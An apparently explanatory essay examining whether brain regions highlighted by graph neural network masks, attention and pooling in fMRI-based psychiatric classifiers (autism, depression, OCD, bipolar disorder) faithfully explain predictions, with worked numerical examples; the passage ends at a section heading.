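# Can the brain regions highlighted by graph neural networks be trusted as explanations of psychiatric diagnoses?

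## Brain graphs, psychiatric classifiers and highlighted regions

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that computes on a graph, which is a network of nodes and links. Researchers turn each brain scan into a graph whose nodes are brain regions, then train a GNN to distinguish people with a psychiatric diagnosis, such as autism or depression, from people without one. Many of these models also produce a score for each region. Researchers highlight the high-scoring regions on a picture of the brain and present them as an explanation of the prediction, and sometimes as a finding about the illness.

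*SlepNet* (Viswanath, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to classify scans of 23 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 28 healthy controls. The network also learned an importance mask, a set of numbers that scale how much each part of the brain contributes to the classification. When plotted on the brain, the mask was brightest over the parietal lobe, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper outer part of the frontal lobe) and the left temporal lobe. Viswanath and colleagues wrote that these regions fit two earlier publications on how OCD patients differ from controls.

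Arguments of this kind are common. *BLEG* (2026) lists top regions for autism, including the precuneus, the amygdala and Heschl's gyrus, and cites earlier studies in support of them. *Distance-Aware Joint Spatio-Temporal Graph Contrastive Learning for Major Depressive Disorder Diagnosis* (2026) ranks connections for depression and calls the top ones "consistent with prior evidence" of abnormalities in prefrontal, cerebellar and other circuits. *LUMINA* (2026), on autism and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, goes a little further and treats agreement with "established findings" as a sign of an effective, interpretable diagnostic model. Not all of these scores come from masks, and the general term for them is attribution, which means any score that assigns part of a model's prediction to a feature of its input.

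How much the agreement matters depends on how we interpret the picture. Following a scan from the scanner to the diagnosis helps show the possible interpretations.

### From scan to brain graph

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the oxygen level of the blood, which changes a few seconds after nearby nerve cells become active. This signal is indirect and noisy, and the scanner records it for each of many small cubes of tissue, called voxels. Most of the classifiers discussed here use resting-state scans, in which the person lies still and has no task. *Aberrant resting-state co-activation network dynamics in major depressive disorder*, for instance, kept only scans with 240 images taken two seconds apart, a total of eight minutes.

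Even at a coarse resolution of 5 mm, a brain scan has more than 10,000 voxels, far more than the number of people in a typical dataset, as Chan, Girish and colleagues (2024) point out in *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI*, a systematic review of 65 studies. Researchers therefore use an atlas to divide the brain into fixed regions, from about 90 to 1,000 of them, and average the voxels in each region. The most popular atlas, AAL, appears in 58% of the reviewed studies, usually in versions with 90 or 116 regions. It derives from the brain of a single healthy young adult, which makes it an odd choice for autistic children. Its regions are also large, so a highlighted precuneus represents an average over a sizeable piece of cortex, and different things may be going on inside it.

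Each region now has one time series. The functional connectivity of each pair of regions is the correlation between their time series. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in perfect step, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. A high value does not imply that nerve fibres join the two regions directly, or that activity in one causes activity in the other.

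Take a brain with three regions and a scan with five images:

| Region | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each region's signal has a mean of 3. Subtracting it turns A into (−2, 0, −1, 2, 1) and B into (−1, 0, −2, 2, 1). Multiplying the two image by image and adding the products gives 2 + 0 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 9. The correlation is this sum divided by a measure of how much the two signals vary, which here is 10 for every pair, so A and B have a correlation of 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.1 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C. With 116 regions instead of three, each person has 116 × 115 / 2 = 6,670 correlations.

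To turn the numbers into a brain graph, make each region a node and decide which pairs get an edge. Suppose the rule is to keep correlations above 0.2. Then A–B and B–C are edges and A–C is not. Each node also needs some data of its own, and the usual choice is its row of the correlation matrix:

- A holds (1, 0.9, 0.1).
- B holds (0.9, 1, 0.3).
- C holds (0.1, 0.3, 1).

Chan and colleagues found rows of this kind in 58.9% of studies, and edges from a thresholded matrix in 47.4%. *A Dual Cross-Attention Graph Learning Framework For Multimodal MRI-Based Major Depressive Disorder* (2026) instead links each region to the ten regions with which it has the highest connectivity. In the OCD graphs of Viswanath and colleagues, edges join neighboring regions, regardless of correlation. Researchers make these choices before training, and the choices limit what a picture can later show, because an edge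 that the rule left out cannot receive a score.

(A minority of studies, 7.7% in the same review, build a population graph, in which each node is a whole person. There a highlighted node is a patient and not a brain region, so these graphs raise different questions.)

### From brain graph to diagnosis

A GNN works in rounds. In one round, every node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, an operation called message passing. Chan and colleagues give the general form

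x′ᵢ = αᵢᵢ xᵢ U + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ W,

where xᵢ is the list of numbers at node i, the sum runs over the neighbours j of that node, U and W are tables of weights that the network learns, and the coefficients α set how much each contribution counts. In some designs the network learns the α as well, and they then go by the name of attention weights. Real networks add a non-linear step after each round.

Suppose we ignore U and W in the three-region brain and let every node take the plain average of itself and its neighbours. Node A averages its row with B's and gets (0.95, 0.95, 0.20). Node B has two neighbours and gets (0.67, 0.73, 0.47). Node C gets (0.50, 0.65, 0.65). Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that after k rounds a node holds information from everything within k edges of it. A has no edge to C, but in a second round it would receive the information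 C passed to B in the first. After a round or two, the numbers at node A no longer describe region A alone, so a score that researchers take from them and display on A may depend a good deal on B.

A diagnosis applies to the whole brain, so the network has to combine the nodes into one summary, a step called the readout. Averaging over the three nodes gives (0.71, 0.78, 0.44). A final layer multiplies these numbers by weights and adds the results. With weights of 1, 1 and −2, the total is 0.61, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 0.65 that the person is a patient. During training, the computer compares such probabilities with the true labels for many people and adjusts all the weights to reduce the error.

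For depression, *SMILE* (2026) starts from a correlation matrix for 116 brain regions, uses a three-layer graph network, and represents each brain graph with 1,024 numbers. A selector keeps 25 edges, about 1% of those eligible, as the evidence for the prediction.

### The labels and the datasets

The "true labels" are clinical diagnoses. Psychiatry has no blood test or scan that could supply better ones, so a clinician diagnoses the person by talking to them and observing them, often using a structured interview.

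One of the two dominant collections is the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE), which pools scans that 17 sites had already made for their own purposes. Di Martino, Yan and colleagues introduced it in *The Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange* with 1,112 people, 539 of them autistic and 573 controls. The sites contributed 20 datasets and did not all diagnose autism in the same way. For 13 datasets, they combined clinical judgment with standard instruments (structured observations, an interview about the person's development, or both). For four they used the instruments alone, and for three they used clinical judgment alone. A second release has since brought the total to 2,226 people, according to *A probabilistic deep learning approach for choroid plexus segmentation*.

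The depression counterpart is REST-meta-MDD, with 1,300 patients and 1,128 controls from 17 Chinese hospitals. In *The DIRECT consortium and the REST-meta-MDD project*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) describe the dataset on behalf of the consortium that built it. Psychiatrists at each site confirmed the diagnoses with a structured interview, according to *Impaired topology and connectivity of grey matter structural networks*, but *Aberrant resting-state co-activation network dynamics in major depressive disorder* reports that some were based on the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual instead. *Brain contrastive modeling reveals depression subtypes with distinct treatment response and progression* drew 1,590 patients and 1,308 controls from a second release.

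In the review by Chan and colleagues, most of the 42 autism studies used ABIDE, and 16 of the 20 depression studies used REST-meta-MDD. *MCDA* (2026) still draws its test subjects from these two collections. Many brain pictures from different laboratories are therefore based on data from the same few thousand people.

Chan and colleagues found that studies with more than 100 scans reported a mean accuracy of 75.7%. It is not obvious what a model with that accuracy has learned, because the diagnostic label is the only information about the illness it gets in training. Anything in the scans that helps it reproduce clinicians' diagnoses will lower its error, whether that comes from the disorder, from medication or from how much people moved in the scanner.

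### What a bright region can mean

One picture of a brain with a bright prefrontal cortex can stand for three different claims.

1. **Reliance.** The model uses data from this region to reach its predictions.
2. **Group difference.** The region differs, on average, between patients and controls.
3. **Mechanism.** The region takes part in causing or maintaining the disorder.

Descriptions of highlighted regions can easily slide from claims about the classifier to claims about the illness. Within a single paragraph, Viswanath and colleagues describe the regions as those that "contribute most to the classification decision", then as those "most predictive of the disorder", and finally speak of insights into the "neural substrates of the psychiatric condition".

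One can in principle test a trained model's reliance on a region, without knowing any psychiatry, by scrambling the region's data and seeing whether the predictions change. Testing for a group difference means comparing people, which doesn't require a classifier. Di Martino and colleagues compared connectivity in 360 autistic males and 403 male controls, adjusting for age, IQ, site and head motion, and found mostly weaker connections in the autistic group. *MCDA* combines elements of both approaches. After training, a separate statistical test compares patients with controls on each of the 6,670 pairs of regions, but it uses the trained network's features, so a positive result is only indirect evidence of a difference in the raw signals.

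A model can rely on a region that does not differ between the groups. Suppose head motion adds the same noise to regions A and C, and only A is abnormal in patients. Subtracting C from A removes the noise, so a model that does this predicts better. It relies heavily on C, even though C is normal in patients. A model can also ignore a region that does differ. If patients differ in both A and B, and the two regions carry nearly the same signal, the model may use only A.

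A group difference can also be too small to be of much use to a classifier. Chen and colleagues report that connectivity within the default mode network, a set of regions more active at rest than during outward-looking tasks, was 0.186 standard deviations lower in 848 depressed patients than in 794 controls. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the curves overlap by about 93%. The difference appeared in patients with recurrent depression but not in first-episode patients who had never taken medication, so lower connectivity might be a consequence of repeated illness or its treatment. It might still be part of the cause in some patients, but comparing averages cannot show whether it is, and neither can training a classifier on the same scans and labels.

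### Faithful, plausible, repeatable

Three words describe how an explanation might deserve trust, and they are not interchangeable.

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly identifies what the model relies on, and *plausible* if it agrees with what experts already believe. Chan and colleagues take these terms from a dispute in language processing over whether attention weights explain anything, where one response was that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. An explanation is *repeatable* if repeating the training, the scanning or the sampling of people produces it again. Chan and colleagues list narrower versions of repeatability. For example, two copies of a network with different random starting weights should give similar explanations, and a little input noise that hardly changes the prediction should not change the explanation much.

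Faithfulness concerns only whether the model relies on the regions a mask highlights. If a model detects head motion, a perfectly faithful mask will highlight the regions where motion shows up. Building the mask into the network does not guarantee that it is faithful. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) warn in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* that explanations produced alongside a model's predictions still need separate validation.

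All three claims require repeatable results if they are to hold beyond one training run and one group of volunteers. However, repeatability does not establish any of them, because a stable artefact also recurs.

Authors argue that highlighted regions are plausible by citing earlier studies that implicated the same regions. This agreement is not direct evidence that the network relies on those regions, because earlier research on OCD, for example, contains no information about how a newly trained network works. It can lend some support to a group difference if the earlier studies were sound and used different people. It supports a mechanism only as far as those studies did, and many of them also compared group averages.

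### What depends on the pictures

Chan and colleagues observe that prediction is rarely the end goal of these models, because clinics seldom adopt them. Researchers want the highlighted regions for what they might reveal about the disorder. Rahman and colleagues likewise list the discovery of scientifically or clinically valuable insights among the main reasons for wanting explanations in health care. A highlighted region can become a candidate biomarker (a measurable sign of the disorder) or the hypothesis for the next study. A misleading one can therefore do more harm than it would if the models were only used to sort scans, because laboratories may use scanner time and volunteers to follow it up.

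Highlighted regions may also influence treatment. The consortium behind REST-meta-MDD hopes that functional imaging will help in "developing individualized neuromodulation targets", meaning the spot in the brain to stimulate in each patient. That plan does not depend on GNN masks, but someone looking for a target could easily turn to the regions a mask highlights. Only the mechanism claim would justify choosing a target this way, because a region can be very useful for telling two groups of scans apart even if stimulating it would help nobody.

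## How a mask is learned and drawn on the brain

During training, a network learns a mask, which is a set of numbers that scale the information it uses. After training, researchers convert these numbers into colours on a brain image, usually after averaging, rescaling or grouping them. Choices at both stages affect which regions appear bright. SlepNet, the network trained on OCD scans, is a simple example of the first stage because its mask has only 60 numbers.

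### Clusters and gates in SlepNet

Viswanath and colleagues build their OCD graphs from a fine-grained atlas, with edges joining neighbouring regions. Spectral clustering first sorts the regions into 60 clusters, and each cluster then gets one mask value, which all its regions share.

Spectral clustering starts from a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − A. The matrix A has a 1 for every pair of nodes with an edge and a 0 for every other pair, and D has each node's number of edges on its diagonal. If x assigns a value to every node, then

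xᵀLx = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all edges. The total is small when neighbours have similar values, so the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues are the patterns that change most slowly from neighbour to neighbour. Spectral clustering uses each region's values in some of these slow patterns as its coordinates, and groups regions whose coordinates are close.

Because edges join adjacent regions, the clusters tend to be compact patches of brain. Viswanath and colleagues wanted compact patches partly because they consider them easier to interpret. They later used up to 500 separate patterns on these graphs, which requires at least 500 regions. A cluster therefore contains more than eight regions on average.

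Each cluster i has one learned weight wᵢ, which determines its gate:

aᵢ = σ(wᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−wᵢ)).

This sigmoid function can produce any value between 0 and 1, although the paper describes it as forcing the value to be 0 or 1. Weights of −4, 0 and 4 give gates of 0.02, 0.50 and 0.98. Every region in a cluster takes the cluster's gate as its mask value.

The published training objective does not push the gate of an uninformative cluster towards 0. Viswanath and colleagues minimise classification error and use weight decay, which shrinks learned weights towards zero during training. But a weight of zero gives a gate of 0.5. If weight decay applies to the gates as well, the gate of a cluster that makes no difference should drift towards 0.5, which would then mean "no information" rather than "half as important".

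The printed formula contains no input, although the paper also says that "this attention changes with input features", which would let the model shift its focus during a scan. After training, wᵢ is a fixed number, so aᵢ is the same for patients and controls and throughout each scan. A gate that responded to the scan would need a formula such as σ(w·xᵢ), where xᵢ is the data in cluster i. Going by the printed formula, everybody has the same mask, so it cannot show that the illness involves different regions in different patients. It also does not indicate whether activity in a bright region is higher or lower in patients than in controls.

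### What the gates control

The gates do not simply multiply the brain signal. They select the part of the graph on which a set of patterns, called Slepian functions, should concentrate. A Slepian function on a graph is a combination of the K slowest patterns of the Laplacian, and it puts as much of its energy as possible on the chosen nodes. Energy here means the sum of the squared values. If S is the set of chosen nodes, the task is to

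maximise Σ z(i)² over the nodes i in S,

where z has length 1 and contains only the K slowest patterns. The solutions come from the eigenvectors of the matrix C = UᵀS_V U, in which U holds the K slow patterns as columns and S_V is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each chosen node and a 0 for the rest.

The three-region brain from the previous section makes this concrete. Suppose A touches B, B touches C, and A and C do not touch. The Laplacian then has three patterns:

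- (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), which is constant.
- (0.71, 0, −0.71), which changes gradually from A to C.
- (0.41, −0.82, 0.41), which reverses at every step.

With only the two slowest patterns, the combination most concentrated on region A is (0.91, 0.37, −0.18), which has 83% of its energy on A, 13% on B and 3% on C. Some energy falls outside A because a pattern on A alone would have to drop straight to zero at B, and slow patterns cannot change that sharply.

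S_V is defined with ones and zeros on its diagonal, but the gates can take values in between. Presumably the gates replace the ones and zeros, so energy in a cluster with a gate of 0.9 counts nine times as much as energy in a cluster with a gate of 0.1.

SlepNet then filters each brain image x with the resulting patterns, which form the columns of a matrix Z:

x̃ = ZΘZᵀx.

The product Zᵀx measures how strongly each pattern is present in the image. The diagonal matrix Θ multiplies each measurement by a learned factor, and Z converts the results back into values on the regions. In image 1 of the earlier example, the three regions differ from their means by −2, −1 and 0, so the match with the pattern above is 0.91 × (−2) + 0.37 × (−1) = −2.19. About a sixth of this comes from region B, although only A was chosen.

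Three such layers feed a classifier. When the classifier makes an error, training adjusts its weights, the factors in Θ and the gates. Changing the gates alters C and therefore all the Slepian functions, so the program has to recompute them during training (or approximate them with a small additional network). Viswanath and colleagues trained two versions. SlepNet-I maximises energy as just described, and SlepNet-II uses a related criterion that also favours smoothness within the selected area.

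It is unclear whether regions with low gates drop out. The example has a second Slepian function, (0, 0.45, 0.89), whose energy lies entirely on B and C. Together, the two functions can express exactly what the two slow patterns could express before A was chosen. If a network keeps all K functions, the mask only reorganises the information, and the factors in Θ determine whether the unchosen regions matter. However, the paper describes Z as "restricted to the selected node subset". If this means that the program sets the functions to zero outside the selection, the other regions are excluded, at least when their gates are zero. With graded gates, there is no sharp boundary at which to cut. SlepNet may therefore still use a region that looks dim in the picture, and only a test on the trained model could show whether it does.

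### Masks over connections

Many other methods put the mask on the connections. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *BrainNNExplainer*, studied 52 people with bipolar disorder and 45 controls, along with a smaller group of people with and without HIV. A year later Cui, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Connectome-Based Brain Disorder Analysis*, developed the approach into a model called IBGNN. Both versions learn one number for each pair of regions and multiply everyone's connectivity matrix W by it:

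W′ = W ⊙ σ(M).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each entry of W by the matching entry of σ(M). In the three-region brain, the correlations are 0.9 for A–B, 0.1 for A–C and 0.3 for B–C. Mask values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 give masked connections of 0.81, 0.05 and 0.12.

To learn the mask, IBGNN minimises a sum of four terms:

L = L_CLF + αL_MASK + βL_SPS + γL_ENT.

L_CLF is the ordinary error against the true diagnoses. The other three terms shape the mask, and α, β and γ scale them to a similar size.

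The **agreement** term is L_MASK = −(1/N) Σ log P(ŷ′ₙ = ŷₙ | G′ₙ), where N is the number of people, ŷₙ is the model's prediction for person n from the full graph, and ŷ′ₙ is its prediction from the masked graph G′ₙ. If the masked graph leads to the same prediction with a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11; at 0.5, it is 0.69. Because the target is the model's own prediction, whether right or wrong, this term trains the mask to explain the model rather than the disease.

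**Sparsity.** L_SPS = Σ Mᵢⱼ adds up all the mask weights, so every connection that stays open has a cost.

**Entropy.** L_ENT = −[M log M + (1 − M) log(1 − M)] penalises undecided values. A value of 0.5 costs 0.69, 0.9 costs 0.33 and 0.99 costs 0.06. (The formula has M where it presumably means σ(M), since a negative number has no logarithm.)

These penalties make the picture easier to read, but they also change what a dark connection means. Suppose two connections carry nearly the same information and the model uses both. Keeping only one preserves the predictions at half the penalty of keeping both, so the mask tends to remove the other. Someone looking at the picture would conclude that the removed connection is unimportant, even though the model was using it.

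Cui and colleagues first train a network on the original graphs, then freeze it and fit the mask, and finally train the network again on masked graphs. The mask is therefore post hoc (fitted to a finished model) in the second step and built in by the third. It was fitted to explain the network from the first step, but the final predictions come from the retrained network, which may use the remaining connections differently.

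Cui and colleagues regard the improvement after retraining as support for the mask. Mean accuracy rose from 71.11% to 75.56% in the bipolar data and from 74.29% to 77.14% in the HIV data. These are averages over five runs, each tested on a tenth of the people, or about nine people in the bipolar data and seven in the HIV data. Over all five runs, the gains amount to two more correct predictions out of 45 in the bipolar data (34 instead of 32) and one more out of 35 in the HIV data (27 instead of 26). These gains are too small to show that the mask helps, let alone that it highlights the right connections.

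The agreement, sparsity and entropy terms come from GNNExplainer, a general method from 2019 for explaining graph networks. Without changing the trained network, it searches for a small part of the input graph that has the most mutual information with the predictions, which roughly means the part that reveals most about them. According to Cui and colleagues, GNNExplainer does this separately for each graph, so every person gets their own mask. They prefer a shared mask because they assume that people with the same disease have similar patterns of connections. That may be reasonable for some conditions, but a diagnosis such as depression may cover several different disturbances, and a shared mask would merge them into one picture that might fit no one very well.

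*Integrated Brain Connectivity Analysis with fMRI, DTI, and sMRI* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) built a shared mask into the network from the start. The study predicted cognitive test scores in healthy people aged 5 to 21, but its method would also work for predicting diagnoses. The mask is σ(V + Vᵀ), where V is a learned matrix. Adding V to its mirror image Vᵀ gives the connection between two regions the same value in both directions. The network multiplies its connections by the mask in every round of message passing. A fixed value of 1 for each region's connection to itself lets the region keep its own data even if the mask blocks all its other connections.

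A single trained network can also produce a different mask for each person. *Structure Matters* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network that takes an individual's connectivity matrix and outputs a probability for each connection. The method divides the connections into groups and keeps one from each, so the number kept is fixed in advance. As a result, the mask can include a connection that isn't useful from one group and leave out useful ones from another.

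Training favors masks whose surviving subgraph helps predict the diagnosis while sharing as little other information as possible with the full graph. Liu and colleagues then use the mask to make altered copies of each brain graph, deleting some of the unselected connections at random and keeping all the selected ones. A later network learns from these copies. Because it can also use the many unselected connections that remain, the selected connections are not a complete account of what the final classifier relies on.

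### Attention and pooling

A graph attention network has coefficients that look like a mask but serve a different purpose: they are the α that weight each neighbour's contribution in message passing. The network computes a raw score eᵢⱼ from the data at nodes i and j, then converts it with the softmax function:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ),

where k runs over the neighbours of i and usually i itself. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The coefficients depend on the scan, so they differ from person to person. They also have a direction, because A may give a lot of weight to B's data while B gives little to A's.

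Each node's coefficients, including one for the node itself, add up to 1, so their size depends on how many neighbours it has. If they are all equal, a node with one neighbour has coefficients of 0.5, and a node with nine has coefficients of 0.1. If researchers drew the raw coefficients, the connections of poorly connected regions would look important only because those regions have few connections. Researchers would still need to test the trained model to find out whether even properly adjusted coefficients explain the prediction.

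Pooling produces scores for regions. BrainGNN, a widely used network for fMRI graphs, has two convolutional layers and then layers that discard part of the graph before the readout, according to *Leveraging Brain Modularity Prior for Interpretable Representation Learning of fMRI* (2023). The regions that survive are the ones it highlights. A common way to rank nodes for this purpose is to give each of them the score

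sᵢ = xᵢ·p / ‖p‖,

where xᵢ is the node's list of numbers and p is a learned list of the same length, and to keep the nodes with the highest scores. After one round of averaging, the nodes of the three-region brain held (0.95, 0.95, 0.20), (0.67, 0.73, 0.47) and (0.50, 0.65, 0.65). With p = (1, 0, −1) the scores are 0.53 for A, 0.14 for B and −0.11 for C. A network that keeps two nodes would drop C. But the numbers at A already include B's data, and those at B include C's, so C can still influence the prediction after it has left the graph.

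The list p is the same for everyone, but the scores depend on the scan, so different people can keep different regions. *Pooling Regularized Graph Neural Network for fMRI Biomarker Analysis* (2020) adds penalty terms that researchers can adjust to move the result between individual-level and group-level explanations. BrainGNN also has penalties, which *Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis* (2025) describes as encouraging a biologically meaningful selection of regions. When such a network selects the same regions in most patients, it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from the scans and how much from the penalties.

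(Some networks pool by merging nodes into clusters instead of discarding them. *Pooling Regularized Graph Neural Network for fMRI Biomarker Analysis* points out that this loses the link back to individual regions, so there is no region score to draw.)

| Method | One mask or one per person | When it is learned | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlepNet | One for everybody, by its printed formula | With the classifier | Clusters of regions |
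| BrainNNExplainer, IBGNN | One for everybody | After the first training, then used in retraining | Connections |
| GNNExplainer | One per person | After training | Connections |
| σ(V + Vᵀ) mask of Qu and colleagues | One for everybody | With the predictor | Connections |
| Edge masker of Liu and colleagues | One per person | Before the final classifier | Connections |
| Graph attention | One per person | With the classifier | Connections, with a direction |
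| BrainGNN pooling | One per person | With the classifier | Regions |

### From learned numbers to region scores

To give each region a score that can be coloured on the brain, SlepNet copies each gate to all regions in its cluster. If one region in a patch of ten is useful to the classifier, all ten are highlighted equally. On the OCD graphs, the result necessarily looks like a set of coherent areas, because the clusters were already compact patches before the network was trained on any diagnoses. A picture in which a large part of one lobe is bright may come from only a few gates. The contiguity is partly imposed by the clustering, so it is not evidence that the network has identified an anatomical unit. For their autism data, Viswanath and colleagues instead used edges based on functional connectivity, so a cluster can include regions from distant parts of the brain.

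The usual way to score regions from a mask over connections is to add up the values on each region's connections. Cui and colleagues do this with the mask values in IBGNN. In the example with mask values of 0.9 for A–B, 0.5 for A–C and 0.4 for B–C, region A ranks first with 1.4, followed by B with 1.3 and C with 0.9. One could also add up the masked connectivity, which is closer to what the network receives. Region B then ranks first with 0.93, followed by A with 0.86 and C with 0.17. Neither sum is wrong, but they rank different regions first.

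Summing mask values can also rank a region with many low values above one with a few high values. In a brain divided into 90 regions, each region has 89 connections. If one region has a mask value of 0.1 on all of them, its total is 8.9. If another has five connections at 0.95 and 84 at 0.04, its total is about 8.1. The first region ranks higher, even though the mask keeps five of the second region's connections at nearly full strength.

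Turning attention into region scores takes even more steps. *HOI-Brain* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) classified scans of 488 autistic people and 537 controls from ABIDE with a transformer, a network in which every region can receive data from every other region. The model computed three attention matrices for each person, based on pairs of regions, on groups of four regions that fluctuate together, and on gaps in the structure that such groups form. Zhao and colleagues took the matrices from the first layer, combined them in a weighted sum, averaged over people, and averaged again to get one score per region.

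Each of these operations discards information. The weights in the sum vary from person to person, but the groups of four receive more than half of the weight on average, so the region scores mostly reflect that one kind of input. The picture leaves out later layers. A transformer also has several attention heads, which are parallel sets of coefficients, and merging them can hide a head that concentrates on a few regions. Averaging over people can also hide differences between them. If a region receives 0.0200 of the attention in half the people and 0.0022 in the other half, its average is 0.0111, the same as if the network spread its attention evenly across regions in everyone.

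Zhao and colleagues describe the last average as a "row-wise mean" of the final matrix. Softmax makes each row of an attention matrix add up to 1, and the rows still add up to 1 after the weighted sum and the averaging over people. With 90 regions, the mean of every row would be 1/90, whatever the network had learned. The published scores vary, so they are probably column means, which measure how much attention a region receives from all the others.

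### Colours and cut-offs

Zhao and colleagues published the scores of all 90 regions, so readers can check how much the top regions stand out. The 90 autism scores add up to 0.9994, which is 1 apart from rounding. Each score is therefore a share of a fixed total, and a network that weighted all regions equally would give each one 0.0111.

The highest score is 0.0133, for the right inferior temporal gyrus, and the lowest is 0.0102. The table shows how a few of the scores would look on two colour scales, where 0 is the darkest colour and 1 the brightest. One scale starts at a score of zero, and the other runs from the lowest score to the highest.

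| Region and rank | Score | Compared with an equal share | Brightness, scale from zero | Brightness, stretched scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right inferior temporal gyrus (1) | 0.0133 | +20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Left supramarginal gyrus (2) | 0.0123 | +11% | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Right rolandic operculum (10) | 0.0117 | +5% | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| An equal share | 0.0111 | 0% | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Right supramarginal gyrus (72) | 0.0107 | −4% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
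| Right postcentral gyrus (90) | 0.0102 | −8% | 0.77 | 0.00 |

Both scales accurately show the same 90 numbers. On the scale that starts at zero, the whole brain would be bright and most people would struggle to find the top region, while on the stretched scale one region is bright and others are black. The left supramarginal gyrus ranks second and the right ranks 72nd, but their scores differ by only 15%.

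The table has no measure of spread, so readers can't tell whether another training run would rank the regions in the same order. Small differences in attention could still matter. A 20% excess might reflect something real if it appeared in every run, and averages over a thousand people may be nearly uniform even when individual matrices are not.

Zhao and colleagues draw only the ten highest-scoring regions. Together these hold 12.0% of the attention, compared with 11.1% if every region had an equal share. The cut-off also splits the regions ranked 9 to 13, which all score 0.0117 to four decimals. The figure includes the right anterior cingulate and the right rolandic operculum but omits the left middle orbitofrontal cortex, the right fusiform gyrus and the right putamen. Omitting the fusiform gyrus, which responds strongly to faces, could affect a discussion of which brain systems autism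 involves.

Other groups show only the connections above a fixed value. Qu and colleagues use a threshold of 0.52. In their mask, a connection whose learned weight is zero has the value σ(0) = 0.5. If the threshold applies to these values, a connection needs a combined weight of only 0.08 to be highlighted. They say that they adjust the threshold to make the pictures clearer. Liu and colleagues draw the top 20 connections from patients' graphs, out of 6,670 possible ones in a brain with 116 regions. This rule always produces 20 connections, even if the mask has learned nothing.

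Viswanath and colleagues state only that brighter regions in the SlepNet pictures have higher learned importance. They do not give a threshold or rescaling rule, or say whether each picture shows one of their ten training runs or an average of all ten. If the pictures were rescaled, gates ranging from 0.48 to 0.53, which barely distinguish between regions, could look the same as gates ranging from 0.05 to 0.95, which distinguish between them clearly.

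A cut-off can even create an apparent difference between patients and controls. In BrainNNExplainer and IBGNN everyone has the same mask, but the papers show separate pictures for the two groups. Anything that distinguishes the pictures must come from the connectivity, since

W′(patients) − W′(controls) = σ(M) ⊙ [W(patients) − W(controls)].

Suppose a connection has a mask value of 0.8 and an average strength of 0.50 in controls and 0.40 in patients. Multiplying by the mask gives 0.40 and 0.32. With a cut-off of 0.35, the connection appears in the picture of the controls but not in that of the patients. A reader would think patients lack the connection, when it is only one fifth weaker in them. The mask itself contains no information about which group has the stronger connection.

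Cui and colleagues apply such a cut-off and report that several connections are missing in patients, for example between parts of the visual system in people with HIV. Their text describes groups, but the caption describes one patient and one control. If the caption is right, ordinary variation between two people might alone explain the result. Separate pictures can still be useful, but directly comparing connectivity in the two groups would answer the same question without a neural network.

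### Surfaces and names

In the final image, software fills each region with a single shade, even if the useful signal came from a small part of it. A picture of the brain's outer surface does not show deep structures such as the amygdala. A flat, see-through view shows them, but regions at different depths overlap. Qu and colleagues left out everything below the cortex before training, so their pictures could not have highlighted the amygdala in any view, however much it mattered.

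Researchers then describe the picture in words, often by grouping regions into functional networks. Cui and colleagues assign regions to eight systems and Liu and colleagues to nine. Grouping makes it easier to compare studies that used different atlases, but it blurs the result, because a finding about two regions becomes a finding about a system that may contain a dozen others. Large systems are also more likely to be highlighted by chance. Twenty regions have 190 possible connections among them and five regions have 10, so if 20 connections were picked at random from a whole brain, most of those within a single system would belong to the large ones.

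The bipolar results in *BrainNNExplainer* show how a broad label can make findings about different parts of the brain seem to agree. Patients had fewer visible connections within what Cui and colleagues call the bilateral limbic network. Their examples are the connections between the pyriform and perirhinal cortex and between the temporopolar and retrosubicular areas, all of which lie in or near the temporal lobe. They then cite evidence that bipolar disorder involves the parietal lobe, and count this as agreement because their grouping places parietal regions in the limbic network.

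Cui and colleagues also measured the grouping by running an algorithm that finds tightly connected communities in a graph, then comparing those communities with the eight systems before and after masking. The masked graph scored about 5% to 7% higher on five measures of agreement. This suggests that the mask favours connections within known systems over connections between them. But healthy brains are also organised into those systems, so a mask could score well on this test without containing anything specific to the disorder.

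The choice of atlas also affects the grouping. When Qu and colleagues repeated their analysis with a 200-region atlas instead of the 360-region atlas shown in their main figures, the most important anatomical measurements stayed the same, but the network patterns in the mask became less distinct.

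## One mask compared with the evidence on obsessive-compulsive disorder

Viswanath and colleagues trained both versions of SlepNet on two OCD datasets and published four brain maps, one for each combination of version and dataset. They report that the parietal, dorsolateral prefrontal and left temporal areas were highlighted in all four, but they specify a hemisphere only for the temporal area. They connect the maps to earlier research in a single sentence, writing that the highlighted regions "align with their roles in differentiating between OCD patients and Healthy Controls".

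To support this, they cite a 2008 review by Menzies, Chamberlain and colleagues, *Integrating evidence from neuroimaging and neuropsychological studies of obsessive-compulsive disorder*, and a small 2019 scanning study by Yang, Luo and colleagues, *Abnormal Regional Homogeneity in Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder and Their Unaffected Siblings*. Checking the claim against both, region by region, shows a looser match than the sentence suggests.

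### Two datasets with the same numbers

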